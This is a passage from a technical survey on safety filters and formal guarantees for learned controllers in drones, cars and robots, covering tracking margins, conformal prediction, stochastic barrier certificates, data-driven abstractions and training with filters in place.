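In one simulation, a car model with five variables followed a planning model with three. The bound on the tracking error was 0.065 length units, and the actual error stayed below 0.05 under random disturbances. In another simulation, a drone model with ten variables followed a point that could move at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction. The bound was about 0.9 metres, and it held under the worst-case wind. Ten variables are normally far too many for reachability methods, but this model splits into separate parts with at most four variables each.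 The four-variable computation took about 12 hours.

A margin of 0.9 metres would make many tasks impossible. The Safe-visor drone, for example, has to stay within half a metre of its vehicle. When the tracking controller can't keep up with the planning model, no fixed bound exists, so Chen and colleagues compute one that grows with time, which is useful for short plans. The robot also has to detect obstacles from a distance of at least the bound plus the greatest distance the planner can move in one step.

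In this design, a learned controller can be the tracker or the planner. As the tracker, it can send any command while the error is below the bound, and the computed tracking controller takes over when the error reaches the bound. As the planner, it needs a second filter, because the proof does not rule out plans that run into an obstacle. That filter can be simple, since it only has to work on the planning model.

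A barrier function on the planning model is one such filter. In *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which it also protects the full model. Let b be the barrier function evaluated on the full machine, and let V now be a measure of the tracking error that shrinks at a rate of at least λV. Suppose also that tracking errors disturb the barrier condition by at most γV, so that b changes at a rate of at least −αb − γV. They combine the two into

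H = (λ − α)b − γV

Substituting the two rates shows that H changes at a rate of at least −αH. If H starts positive, it therefore stays positive, and so does b when λ > α. This condition requires the tracking error to decay faster than the filter allows the machine to approach danger.

The drawback is a smaller set of safe starting states, those with b ≥ γV/(λ − α). If α is 1 and γV starts at 0.4, b must start at 0.1 or more with a fast tracker (λ = 5) and at 0.8 or more with a slow one (λ = 1.5). Unlike the fixed FaSTrack margin, this margin shrinks to zero as the error does. But V doesn't shrink towards zero if a steady wind keeps pushing the machine off course, and designers then need an extension of the result to errors that stay bounded.

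### Margins estimated from trials

All these margins depend on a model of the tracking error. Recent work estimates the margin from trials instead, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) run the real system on N planning problems and record the largest distance between the planned and actual paths in each. They sort these N distances and use the one with rank k as the margin q:

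k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

P(largest distance on a new problem ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

α is the tolerated probability of failure. This works because, if the new problem comes from the same source as the old ones, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1. With 100 trials and an α of 0.1, the margin is the 91st smallest distance. With an α of 0.001, k would be 101, but there are only 100 distances, so the method gives no margin. A guarantee as strict as the 0.1 per cent in the motor study would need at least 999 trials.

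The test used a simulated drone with six state variables, random disturbances and a learned planning model. With a guaranteed level of 90 per cent, all the plans the planner returned succeeded, compared with about 55 per cent without a margin. The planner found fewer solutions as the margin grew, because a larger margin closes off narrow passages.

The guarantee is an average over planning problems. If 80 per cent of the problems are easy and always succeed, a 90 per cent guarantee allows the other 20 per cent to fail half the time. The guarantee also depends on how the planner chooses a plan, because, as *JEPA-Shield* (2026) points out, a bound of this kind does not hold for all candidate plans at once. A planner that picks the most promising of 50 plans may pick one because its predicted path is too optimistic.

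Natraj and colleagues deal with this by taking the largest distance over every command sequence that solves the problem on the planning model. This maximum would cover any choice the planner makes, but it is generally impossible to compute, so they approximate it by trying ten sequences per problem. The proof applies only to the exact maximum.

The main weakness of a wrapper is that it assumes future runs resemble the trials. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) states explicitly that its controller's prediction errors in operation must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. A retrained network may steer the machine into conditions that the trials never covered, and then the bound no longer holds. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) avoids this problem by applying conformal prediction to complete runs of a trained tracking controller,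 as long as nobody changes the controller afterwards. The guarantees of the other methods in this section hold for any network.

However, the errors within one run may depend on each other. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the error of a state estimate and treats each run's whole sequence of errors as one sample. The bound therefore still holds when a gust lasts for many steps, which would violate the independent-noise assumption of the ε and δ method. The trials need measurements of the full state, which a laboratory can often provide even if the machine in operation can't. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) derives a margin that varies with how far the controller had to relax its own constraints during the run.

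### What noise does to these promises

Simplex, reachability and FaSTrack, like a classical shield, can handle Gaussian noise only by treating it as bounded, and their guarantees no longer hold once the noise exceeds the bound. A predictive filter may then have no plan to follow. For a barrier function, the designer can require the inequality to hold on average, or with high probability at each step. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn that such step-by-step conditions let the risk accumulate, as δ does over a long horizon.

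A stochastic barrier certificate limits the total. The designer looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average:

expected next B ≤ B(x) + c

The probability of a violation then satisfies

P(violation within H steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cH

If each run stops at its first violation or after H steps, whichever comes first, the average value of B at the stopping point is at most B(x₀) + cH. B is at least 1 when a run ends in a violation and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of a violation is at most this average, and therefore at most B(x₀) + cH.

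The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. Take the earlier cart without inertia, x′ = x + u + w, where w has a standard deviation of 0.02, the walls are at −1 and 1, and a controller halves the cart's distance from the centre at every step. Its actual risk of hitting a wall in 600 steps from the centre is practically zero. With B = x², c is 0.0004 and the bound on that risk is 24 per cent. With B = x⁴, c is 0.000000576 and the bound is 0.035 per cent.

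A filter can enforce the condition on B for any network by rejecting every command that would raise B by more than c on average. With B = x⁴, setting c to 0.01/600 guarantees a risk of at most 1 per cent over 600 steps. But the filter then rejects every command that doesn't move the cart back towards the centre once it is more than about 0.08 away, although the walls are at 1. A better B would allow more commands. The risk Vₙ from the backward recursion meets the condition with c = 0 under the fallback, if B may depend on the number of steps left, but computing it requires the grid again.

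Wang and colleagues compute in advance the long-term probability of staying safe and use it in place of h. The filter then limits how fast this probability may fall. This limit is a linear constraint on the command when the command enters the machine's dynamics linearly. The run-time check covers only the immediate future, yet it controls a long-term risk. However, the risk over the whole run can still build up if the period that the probability covers keeps moving forward with time.

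### Comparison with the abstraction method

The filters in this section mostly enforce simple requirements, such as staying inside a set. A designer can add memory by using a different barrier function for each automaton state, but must then prove that the controlled system is inside the new safe set whenever the automaton changes state. This condition plausibly holds for the motor with two speed bands, because the inner band that triggers the stricter limits lies well within them. With many automaton states, the designer needs a separate proof for every transition.

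The abstraction method handles both such requirements and Gaussian noise in a single calculation. It is the weaker choice when the machine has many relevant state variables or the guarantee must hold indefinitely. In the table, "about 5" refers to grid-based reachability, and barrier functions and predictive filters handle bounded disturbances only in their robust versions.

| Method | Requirement | Disturbances | State variables | Work per step | Guarantee |
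|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Stay in a set | Bounded | Depends on how the designer finds the region | Check whether a state is in a set | No violation at any time |
| Reachability | Stay in a set, or reach one safely | Bounded, worst case | About 5 | Table lookup | No violation at any time |
| Control barrier function | Stay in a set | Bounded | No fixed limit once h is known | Small optimisation | No violation at any time |
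| Predictive filter | Limits on states and commands | Bounded | No fixed limit | Optimisation of a whole plan | No violation while the solver finds plans |
| Layered, computed margin | Avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Bounded, worst case | About 5 in each independent part | Planning and a table lookup | Real path always within the margin |
| Layered, margin from trials | Avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Similar to those in the trials | No fixed limit | Planning | Average success rate over similar tasks |
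| Stochastic barrier certificate | Stay in a set | Gaussian noise | No fixed limit once B is known | Evaluate an average | Violation probability at most B(x₀) + cH |
| Abstraction with ε and δ | Any finite automaton | Gaussian noise and an opponent | About 3 after reduction | Table lookup and a short sum | Violation probability at most η within H steps, with a sound supervisor rule |

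## When the model itself is learned from data

Most of the methods so far assume that the system's equations and the size of the noise are known. For many machines, such equations don't exist or aren't trusted, so the designer has to learn the model from measurements. An unlucky set of measurements can produce a wrong model, so the guarantee needs a second number to account for that chance.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, divide the methods into two groups. Indirect methods first identify a model and then use it as in the earlier sections, so they need a bound on the difference between that model and the machine. According to the survey, this difference is hard to quantify, which restricts such methods mainly to linear systems and a few classes of nonlinear ones. Direct methods build an abstraction or a safety certificate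 directly from the data.

### Confidence and probability

A guarantee based on random data has this form:

P over the data [ P over the noise (the run meets the requirement) ≥ p ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability p is over the noise while the machine operates, and the outer probability 1 − α, called the confidence, is over the data. If many designers each collected their own data and followed the same procedure, at least a fraction 1 − α of them would end up with a true statement about p. An individual designer can't tell whether their own statement is true.

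With p = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the probability of a good run, averaged over the draw of the data, is at least 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. Suppose a company equips 1,000 drones with a wrapper built from one data set. With 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 10 of them should fail on a given mission. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the guarantee sets no limit on failures, and all 1,000 drones could fail together. The average allows for about 60 failures, which is close to neither outcome. A method with no uncertainty about the model and a p of 0.9405 would have the same average, but its guarantee would rule out the loss of the whole fleet.

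More data reduces α or tightens the model, while a better fallback raises p. Repeated flights don't average out a bad model, because each flight draws new noise but uses the same data. A designer should therefore report p and α separately. The guarantee for the conformal margins in the previous section is only an average over both the data and the flight noise.

### Counting transitions

The most direct construction fills in an interval model by counting. For every cell and command, the designer records where the machine goes and turns the counts into ranges of probability. Nazeri and colleagues do this for their factored model, one axis at a time. They don't know the equations, but they do know a Lipschitz constant L for each axis, a limit on how fast the next state can change as the present state changes. Their construction has five steps:

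1. For each cell and command, collect the samples that started in that cell with a command close to the chosen one.
2. Widen each observed next state into a box that contains the next state from every point of the cell under the same noise.
3. Project the box onto each axis.
4. Count how many projected boxes lie entirely inside each interval of the axis, and how many touch it.
5. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the probability and the second into an upper bound.

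For example, suppose a cart with L = 1 starts at 0.83, in the cell from 0.8 to 0.9, and lands at 0.62. The furthest point of the cell is 0.07 away, so with the same noise every start in the cell would have landed between 0.55 and 0.69. This box overlaps two intervals but fits inside neither, so it raises the upper count for both and the lower count for neither.

The last step uses Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for the success rate of a repeated yes-or-no trial. Each bound may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities must add up to at most α. The largest case study, a simulated planar robot with four state variables, shows what this involves:

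- The grid has 810,000 cells and 9 commands, which makes 7.29 million pairs of cell and command.
- With 25,000 samples for each pair, the data set has 182 billion transitions.
- Each pair needs an upper and a lower bound for about 120 intervals, so there are 1.75 billion bounds in all.
- With α = 0.05, each bound may fail with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion.
- A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) then puts the sampling error of each estimate at about 0.022.
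- The best controller on the resulting model reaches the goal with a probability of at least 86.84 per cent.

With 95 per cent confidence, the robot reaches its goal at least 86.84 per cent of the time. Averaged over possible datasets, it does so at least 82.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how the guaranteed percentage depends on the number of samples per pair.

| System | State variables | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 25,000 samples |
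|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 91.76 | 98.47 | 99.70 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | 49.41 | 81.26 | 90.84 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 3 | 26.80 | 75.99 | 92.19 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 50.15 | 78.80 | 86.84 |

For the wheeled vehicle, an ordinary interval model built from the same data guaranteed only 0.09 per cent with 1,000 samples and 86.06 per cent with 25,000. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer bounds, so each gets a larger share of α. Projecting the boxes also helps, because a box only has to fit inside an interval on one axis at a time.

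Raising the confidence level in this method takes relatively few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For the planar robot, going from 95 to 99.9999 per cent confidence would take about 45 per cent more samples for the same sampling error. An α of one in a million is negligible compared with most values of p, so a designer who can simulate freely has little reason to settle for an α of 0.05.

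The confidence statement covers every controller on the abstraction at once. A designer can therefore optimise the fallback on the same data, and a learned controller can choose freely among the model's commands, without using up more of α. The statement doesn't cover the choice of grid. A designer who tries ten grids on one data set and keeps the best result has ten chances of being misled, so the α for each grid should be a tenth of the total.

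The number of samples is the main obstacle on real machines. One transition of the planar robot takes one second, so the full data set would take about 5,800 years to record, and even the smallest data set would take 230 years. In practice, the method suits machines that have a trusted simulator whose equations are inaccessible or too complicated to analyse.

Counting also can't distinguish an impossible transition from one that hasn't occurred yet. If 25,000 samples never left the grid along some axis, the upper bound on the probability of that event is still about 0.1 per cent. This matters little for the tasks in the table, which all involve reaching a target. But if the planar robot had to stay on its grid for 600 steps, the possible exits along four axes would add up, and the guarantee could not exceed about 10 per cent. Limiting their total probability to 1 per cent would take nearly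 six million samples per pair. A designer who knows a hard limit on the motion can rule out such exits from the start.

### Sampling whole runs

Another construction records short runs instead of single steps. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) consider machines without noise, in which only the starting state is random. Their method needs only a label for the region the machine is in, not a measurement of the full state. Each abstract state is a recent history of labels and commands, and one history can follow another if the two overlap correctly and the data contain the combined sequence.

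The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, a new random run is unlikely to contain a sequence missing from the abstraction. The bound on the probability of such a sequence depends on the smallest number of recorded runs that together contain every observed sequence. In one example, 633 runs out of a million were enough, and the bound was 0.000749, slightly more than 633 in a million.

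Their first case study is a linear system with two state variables, nine regions and three commands. They sampled two million pairs of a starting state and a sequence of four commands, and found 342 distinct sequences. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the probability that a new random run contains an unseen sequence is at most 0.000151.

This figure assumes random commands, but a controller chooses its commands. From some starting states, perhaps only one of the 3⁴ = 81 command sequences produces new behaviour. A controller might choose that sequence every time, although random sampling would find it only one time in 81. Coppola and colleagues therefore multiply the bound by 81 to get 0.0123. With the stated confidence, the abstraction covers everything that can happen from at least 98.77 per cent of starting states, whatever the commands. A controller that succeeds on the abstraction within four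 steps therefore succeeds on the machine with at least that probability.

The multiplication makes the guarantee hold for any network, but the factor grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten steps and three commands, the factor is 59,049, and the bound of 0.000151 becomes useless. Coppola and colleagues extend the horizon in other ways. Their linear system contracts, so after five steps every run has entered a region where the label no longer changes. A million runs of five steps then gave a bound of 0.0618 that holds for any horizon. If a designer knows only how much one step can reduce the distance between nearby states, the original four-step data give a bound of 0.141 for five steps.

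The factor disappears if the controller is fixed before the sampling begins. In the mountain car problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 250 steps. With a million runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the abstraction method had a failure bound of 0.0240, even though it held each command for 50 steps to keep the factor at 32. Coppola and colleagues then used 50,000 runs to train a controller by reinforcement learning and the other 950,000 to check it. This gave a bound of 0.0143, and the car arrived about 39 steps sooner on average. But that bound covers only one controller, and it no longer holds after any further training.

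Coppola and colleagues point out that the bound does not hold for longer runs built by chaining together single steps sampled evenly over the state space. Suppose the data miss the behaviour in 0.1 per cent of the state space, and the machine's motion leads every run into that part. A random single step then has a 0.001 probability of meeting something new, but a long run is certain to.

### Known equations with unknown parameters

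Much less data may be enough if the designer knows the form of the equations. Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations*, use the model

x′ = θᵀf(x, u) + w

where f is a known list of functions of the state and command, w is Gaussian noise of known size, and θ contains the unknown parameters. They use Bayesian linear regression to find a best estimate θ̂ and a credible set Θ, an ellipsoid around it that contains θ with probability 1 − α. They then prove one approximate probabilistic relation that holds for every θ in Θ, and compute the fallback from θ̂.

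With θ unknown, the wrapper can't separate the noise that it copies to the abstract system from model error. Schön and colleagues count the error as part of the noise:

ŵ = w + (θ − θ̂)ᵀf(x, u)

The wrapper can compute ŵ without knowing θ, so the same fallback works for every model in the set. But ŵ now has a bell curve with a shifted centre, while the abstraction assumes an unshifted one. A sub-probability coupling, which *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* introduced, matches only the part where the two curves overlap. Its total probability is less than 1, and the missing part is δ:

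δ(x̂, û) = 1 − 2Φ(−½√r ‖f(x̂, û)‖)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and r measures the size of the credible set relative to the noise. Because δ grows with f, it is largest far from the centre of the state space and for strong commands. Schön and colleagues calculate δ for each state and command because a single worst-case value would loosen the bound everywhere.

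Small errors in θ are surprisingly expensive. Suppose the cart's motor is up to 1 per cent stronger or weaker than estimated. A command of 0.3 then shifts the next position by up to 0.003, or 15 per cent of the noise's standard deviation of 0.02. The resulting δ is 6 per cent per step. If the strength of the motor is the only unknown and the test commands are as large as those in operation, then with α = 0.05

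δ ≈ 0.78/√N

for N samples, whatever the size of the noise. A million samples give a δ of about 0.0008, which adds up to 0.6 per cent over the two cars' 8 steps and 37 per cent over the drone's 600. Keeping δ below the drone's limit of 0.000017 would take about two billion samples.

For the cart, an abstraction without noise avoids most of this increase in δ, because the wrapper then has no noise to reconstruct and the feedback absorbs the model error. With an ε of 0.25, the same 1 per cent error raises δ only from 0.00018 to 0.00032. The drawback is the larger ε. Schön and colleagues also state that the coupling can compensate for unknown parameters only in state variables that noise affects.

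They tested the method on a two-dimensional package delivery task, using 10⁴ to 10⁶ samples and 90 per cent confidence. The guarantee improved as the credible set shrank. The simulated robot delivered the package in 99 of 100 example runs from one starting state. In a second test, they treated part of the equations in the heating problem with seven state variables as unknown. With a million samples, the whole procedure took less than 100 seconds because the identified model could still be reduced to two variables before gridding.

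The 90 per cent in these tests is the probability that θ lies in the set, given the data and a prior, which is the designer's assumption about θ before seeing any data. This differs from the confidence in the counting methods. If the prior is badly wrong, the set may capture the true value in fewer than 90 per cent of repeated experiments. With a broad prior and a million samples, the difference is probably small.

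### Gaussian processes

If the form of the equations is unknown too, a designer can fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at every point with an error bar. The error bar is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. To build an interval model, the designer fits one process per state variable and computes an error bound that holds with confidence 1 − α. For each starting cell and command, an optimiser finds the smallest and largest probability of reaching every other cell, over all points in the starting cell and all errors within the bound.

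The error bound is the weak point. It depends on a kernel, a function that expresses how smooth the designer expects the dynamics to be. Nazeri and colleagues note that valid bounds are hard to obtain when the kernel's settings are unknown. Exact fitting is also computationally heavy, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of samples.

Schön and colleagues estimated what this method would need for the seven-variable heating problem, with nine intervals per axis and three commands. They counted more than 68 trillion transitions, which would fill 500 terabytes per matrix. Their computer could optimise 3.6 transitions per second. They extrapolated the error bounds to a million points from fits with at most 5,000, and the results were above 3 on most axes. Bounds that large, compared with the cells and the noise, would make the guaranteed probability zero. Schön and colleagues developed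 a competing method, and the heating problem suits it. Their estimate is not evidence against Gaussian processes for machines with two or three variables.

### Learning the relation itself

A designer can also treat both systems as black boxes and learn the connection between them. For example, the designer can choose a formula with adjustable coefficients for the simulation function, which bounds the gap over a whole run, and fit the coefficients so that the required inequality holds with a margin at many sampled pairs of states. A Lipschitz constant then extends the inequality to the pairs between the samples.

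Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, replace the formula with neural networks. A network V scores each pair of a concrete and an abstract state from 0 to 1. A pair belongs to the relation if its score is at least 0.5 and the two states' outputs are within ε of each other. A second network, K, is the interface function. Both systems must be free of noise, so δ is zero.

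The check covers all pairs with close outputs by small cubes of width s. At the centre of each cube, it tests for every sampled abstract command whether the next outputs are close with a margin γ, and whether the scores clear 0.5 by a margin η. The margins must be large enough to cover the rest of the cube. For V itself, this means

L_V × s/2 ≤ η

where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V. The designer can compute an upper limit on L_V and on the corresponding constant for K from the networks' weights, but has to know the Lipschitz constants of the two systems. Training continues until all the tests pass. Nobody draws the test points at random, so this guarantee has no α. If the assumed constants are right, it is certain.

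In a test on two vehicle models, ε was 0.02, s was 0.002, and the check covered 50 million points. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics card. L_V was 23, so the left side of the inequality was 0.023, far below the η of 0.3. The outputs stayed close in a simulation of 1,000 steps. A test on a double pendulum used 1.5 million points and took 12 hours.

However, one of the published conditions can't hold. It requires every sampled pair with a score of at least 0.5 + η to lead to a pair whose score is higher by at least η. With an η of 0.3, a pair that scores 0.8 would have to lead to one that scores at least 1.1, but V never exceeds 1. The proof still works if the next score is at least 0.5 + η and the change in score within a cube, after one step, is at most η. For the vehicle's constants, this change is about 0.026, so the margins would be ample. The training also pushes the next score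 towards 1, so the trained network may well satisfy this weaker condition, but a designer who uses the method should test for it.

The learned interface for the vehicle had a Lipschitz constant of about 0.00008, so it sends almost the same command whatever the abstract vehicle does. Such an interface can keep two outputs close together only if the commands hardly affect them. The cart's interface, by contrast, passes on the abstract command in full.

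The number of cubes grows exponentially with the combined number of state variables in the two systems. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that a relation may still exist even if training doesn't converge.

### Which assumptions the guarantee rests on

The methods in this section replace known equations with assumptions about the data, and the assumptions vary by method. Most violations of these assumptions show up in the prediction errors, which are the differences between the observed next states and those the model predicts.

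| Assumption | Typical breach | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | One long recording with gusts that last for many steps | Errors at neighbouring steps tend to have the same sign |
| Noise of the assumed kind | Occasional jolts in a model with Gaussian noise | Several errors beyond five standard deviations in a million samples, where 0.6 would be normal |
| A limit on how fast the dynamics change | A wheel that suddenly slips | Two nearby states with the same command end up further apart than the limit allows |
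| Data from the whole region of operation | Faster flight than in any test | Empty cells, or a history that the abstraction doesn't contain |
| No change since the data collection | A worn motor or a new payload | The average error drifts away from zero |

Dependent samples make the bounds too narrow without changing the estimates much. If each gust lasts for ten steps, 25,000 consecutive samples may carry no more information than 2,500 independent ones, in which case the true sampling error is about three times the calculated one. Resetting the machine to a new state before each sample helps only if the noise changes too.

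Data can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. The steepest change found in a data set is at most the true maximum, so a constant estimated from samples is likely to be too small. When the machine is noisy, a designer has to compare averages over repeated trials, since two single outcomes may differ from noise alone.

Poor data coverage is harmless in some methods and dangerous in others. In a counting method, a cell without samples has a probability range from 0 to 1 for every transition, so the guarantee falls and the designer notices. A regression model extrapolates beyond its data. Suppose the list of functions f lacks a drag force that grows with the square of the speed. Slow test flights may show no sign of it, but at three times the speed the force is nine times as large. The credible set doesn't account for the missing force, because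 it covers only errors in the listed terms. The wrapper should therefore record the range of states and commands in the data and, when the machine leaves that range, hand control to a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned model.

A change in the machine is hard to detect in time. Suppose the model limits some transition to a probability of 1 per cent, and the transition occurs 30 times in 1,000 visits to the same cell. If the model still held, the chance of this would be less than one in a million, so the result is overwhelming evidence of a change. But at ten steps per second, 1,000 visits take at least 100 seconds, which is longer than the 60 seconds the drone's guarantee covers.

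## Limiting the performance lost to filtering

Adding a filter after training changes the system that the network learned to control. Suppose a robot's network learned to take the shortest path to a goal, and this path passes too close to a post. The filter stops the robot in front of the post. This situation did not occur in training, so the network keeps commanding the robot to go straight ahead. The filter blocks each command, and the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

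*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called chattering, in which the network's unsafe commands keep triggering the filter and the machine oscillates. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction also does not account for where the correction leads. If steering left around the post takes the robot to the goal and steering right takes it into a dead end, the filter still picks whichever direction is closer to the network's command.

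*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the performance loss on a simulated car that earns reward for circling inside a walled area. Networks trained with the filter in place earned an average return (total reward) of 19.2. Networks trained without it earned 9.0 once it was switched on, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. The filter was a neural network that learned from different data in the two cases, which may account for part of the gap.

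### Training with the filter in place

The obvious remedy is to include the filter in the training simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The designer can make the filter part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm treats its corrections like unknown physics, or make it part of the controller and train the network and filter together. The first way works with standard algorithms and any filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that joint training through a differentiable filter needs extra assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the system.

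A weakness of treating the filter as part of the environment is that many commands then have the same effect. If a filter limits a cart's acceleration to at most −1, commands of 0 and 2 both become −1 and earn the same reward. The network may therefore settle on commands far beyond the limit. A penalty for each correction discourages this. A constant penalty makes −1 better than 0 or 2, while a penalty proportional to the correction also makes 0 better than 2.

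Such a penalty doesn't have to reduce the best achievable return. As long as the filter leaves its own corrections unchanged, a network that proposes the corrected command itself avoids the penalty and moves the machine in the same way. During training, however, random exploration near a limit triggers many corrections, so a heavy penalty can teach the network to stay too far from the limit.

Training with a filter can also take less data, because the network explores only safe states. *Safety Filtering While Training* measures the trained network's performance with the filter on, whereas some other methods aim to phase the filter out. Performance with the filter on is the relevant measure for a wrapped system.

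### Why a permissive filter need not cost performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a network trained through a filter can do as well as the best safe controller. Their safety requirement is stricter than a limit η on the risk, because the machine must avoid failure forever with probability 1. They assume the following:

- Every training run starts in the largest safe set, which contains all states from which some controller can meet this requirement.
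- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter replaces every command that could take the machine out of the largest safe set, and passes every other command unchanged.
- The filter's decision depends only on the present state and the proposed command.

The argument then has five steps:

1. The filter keeps the machine in the largest safe set, so training is safe however bad the network is.
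2. For the learning algorithm, the machine and filter together are an ordinary environment with fixed rules. An algorithm that converges on such environments also converges on this one, if it still explores enough.
3. The filter can output every safe command and no unsafe one. Choosing the best command through the filter φ is therefore the same as choosing the best safe command:

   max over all u of [r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ × expected V(x′)] = max over safe u of [r(x, u) + γ × expected V(x′)]

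Here r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and V is the best return from the next state x′, which depends on the command actually sent. An equation of this kind has only one solution V, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe controller. The network and filter send the same commands in operation as in training, so a network that comes within some margin of the best return in training is within the same margin of the best safe controller in operation.

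The argument doesn't depend on which safe command the filter substitutes. The same steps show that training with a stricter filter can still reach the best return among the controllers that the filter would never correct. The lost performance therefore comes from safe commands that the filter blocks, and a more permissive filter can recover it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a Safe-visor wrapper. With Gaussian noise, the drone's largest safe set is empty, as a classical shield's winning region would be. The supervisor's decision also depends on the abstract state, the automaton state, the steps left and the risk already spent. If the network receives only the drone's state, the supervisor may accept a command at one moment and reject it at the next, with nothing in the network's inputs to explain the difference. Adding these quantities to the inputs makes the rules fixed again, so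 the weaker conclusion for stricter filters applies.

The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't bound training time. It covers simple algorithms with convergence proofs, such as tabular Q-learning, but a large network may stop improving well below the best return.

Oh et al. tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. They had no exact filter, so they first trained a fallback controller. One filter simulates the proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and passes the command if the car comes safely to a stop. Another uses a trained network's estimate of whether the car is safe.

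The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that trained without a filter. Returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the standard methods, and on the circling task the controller learned fastest and earned the highest return with the simulating filter. The violation counts cover only the 100,000 or 150,000 training steps on each task, not the two million simulated steps in which the fallback learned. The simulating filter also needs a simulator that matches the car exactly.

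### Sets of commands that keep the guarantee

An ordinary interface function turns each abstract command into a single concrete one, so the finished fallback leaves no room to save energy or time. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, introduce set-valued interface functions, which turn each abstract command into a set of concrete ones. Each set contains all commands within some radius of a centre. (They call the radius ε, but it is unrelated to the distance between outputs.)

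Their abstraction is an interval model whose bounds allow for every command in a set as well as every state in a cell. For example, the lower bound for moving from cell s to cell s′ under abstract command a is

min over x in s and u in the set for a of P(next state in s′, given x and u)

The designer then finds the abstract commands with the highest guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement. This probability allows for the worst command in each set, so the controller can pick any command in the set.

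In the tests, an optimiser chose the command that minimised a combination of distance from the target and control effort over the next three or five steps. If the optimiser finds no solution, the controller can send the centre of the set without weakening the guarantee. The next table shows the main results, each averaged over 100 simulated runs. A radius of 0 means the set contains a single command, and the vehicle has one radius for each of its two commands.

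| System | Radius | Guaranteed probability | Average cost | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 | – |
| Mass on a line | 0.1 | 0.992 | 137.5 | 0.5 s |
| Mass on a line | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 | 0.7 s |
| Mountain car | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 | – |
| Mountain car | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 | 7.1 s |
| Mountain car | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 | 7.1 s |
| Vehicle | 0; 0 | 0.997 | 1,770.7 | – |
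| Vehicle | 0.15; 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 | 5.1 s |
| Vehicle | 0.2; 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 | 5.3 s |

For the mountain car, the cost fell by 53 per cent and the control effort by 61 per cent, while the guaranteed probability fell by less than half a percentage point. For the vehicle, the cost fell by only 2.3 per cent. These gains are partly due to the baseline, which maximised the guaranteed probability and ignored the cost. As the sets grow, the guaranteed probability falls slowly at first and then sharply, so a designer has to try several radii.

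The optimiser may be too slow for real use. It took 7 seconds per command for the mountain car, which has a time step of 2 units, and 5 seconds for the vehicle, which has a time step of 1 unit. If these units are seconds, each command would arrive several steps late.

A learned controller could replace the optimiser, with the wrapper moving each proposed command to the nearest one in the set. Riccardi and colleagues didn't test this, and they state their theorem only for controllers that use just the current state, but the worst-case calculation covers any way of choosing within the sets. The wrapper would then need no running risk budget, which avoids the flaw in the published Safe-visor rule. However, each set stays close to one command chosen for safety, so the wrapper would constantly correct a network whose commands were very different.

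### Learning the filter as well

An exact filter may be impossible to compute for machines with dozens of state variables. The two methods below learn a filter instead, so the evidence for their safety consists of measured rates.

FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains one network to estimate Q(x, u), the greatest future harm if the machine executes u and then takes the safest available commands. Harm is positive in unsafe states. The filter is another network, which learns to correct proposed commands by minimising

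‖sent command − proposed command‖² + c × max(0, Q(x, sent command) + margin)

The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises commands whose estimated harm is too high. If every command is unsafe, a large weight c moves the filter's output towards the least harmful one. The task network trains through the filter, and its reward does not penalise triggering the filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated 29-joint humanoid robot that had to stay out of protected areas. They compared it with barrier filters added to a network trained without one. Each row below covers 4,096 runs, and a smaller α means a stricter barrier filter.

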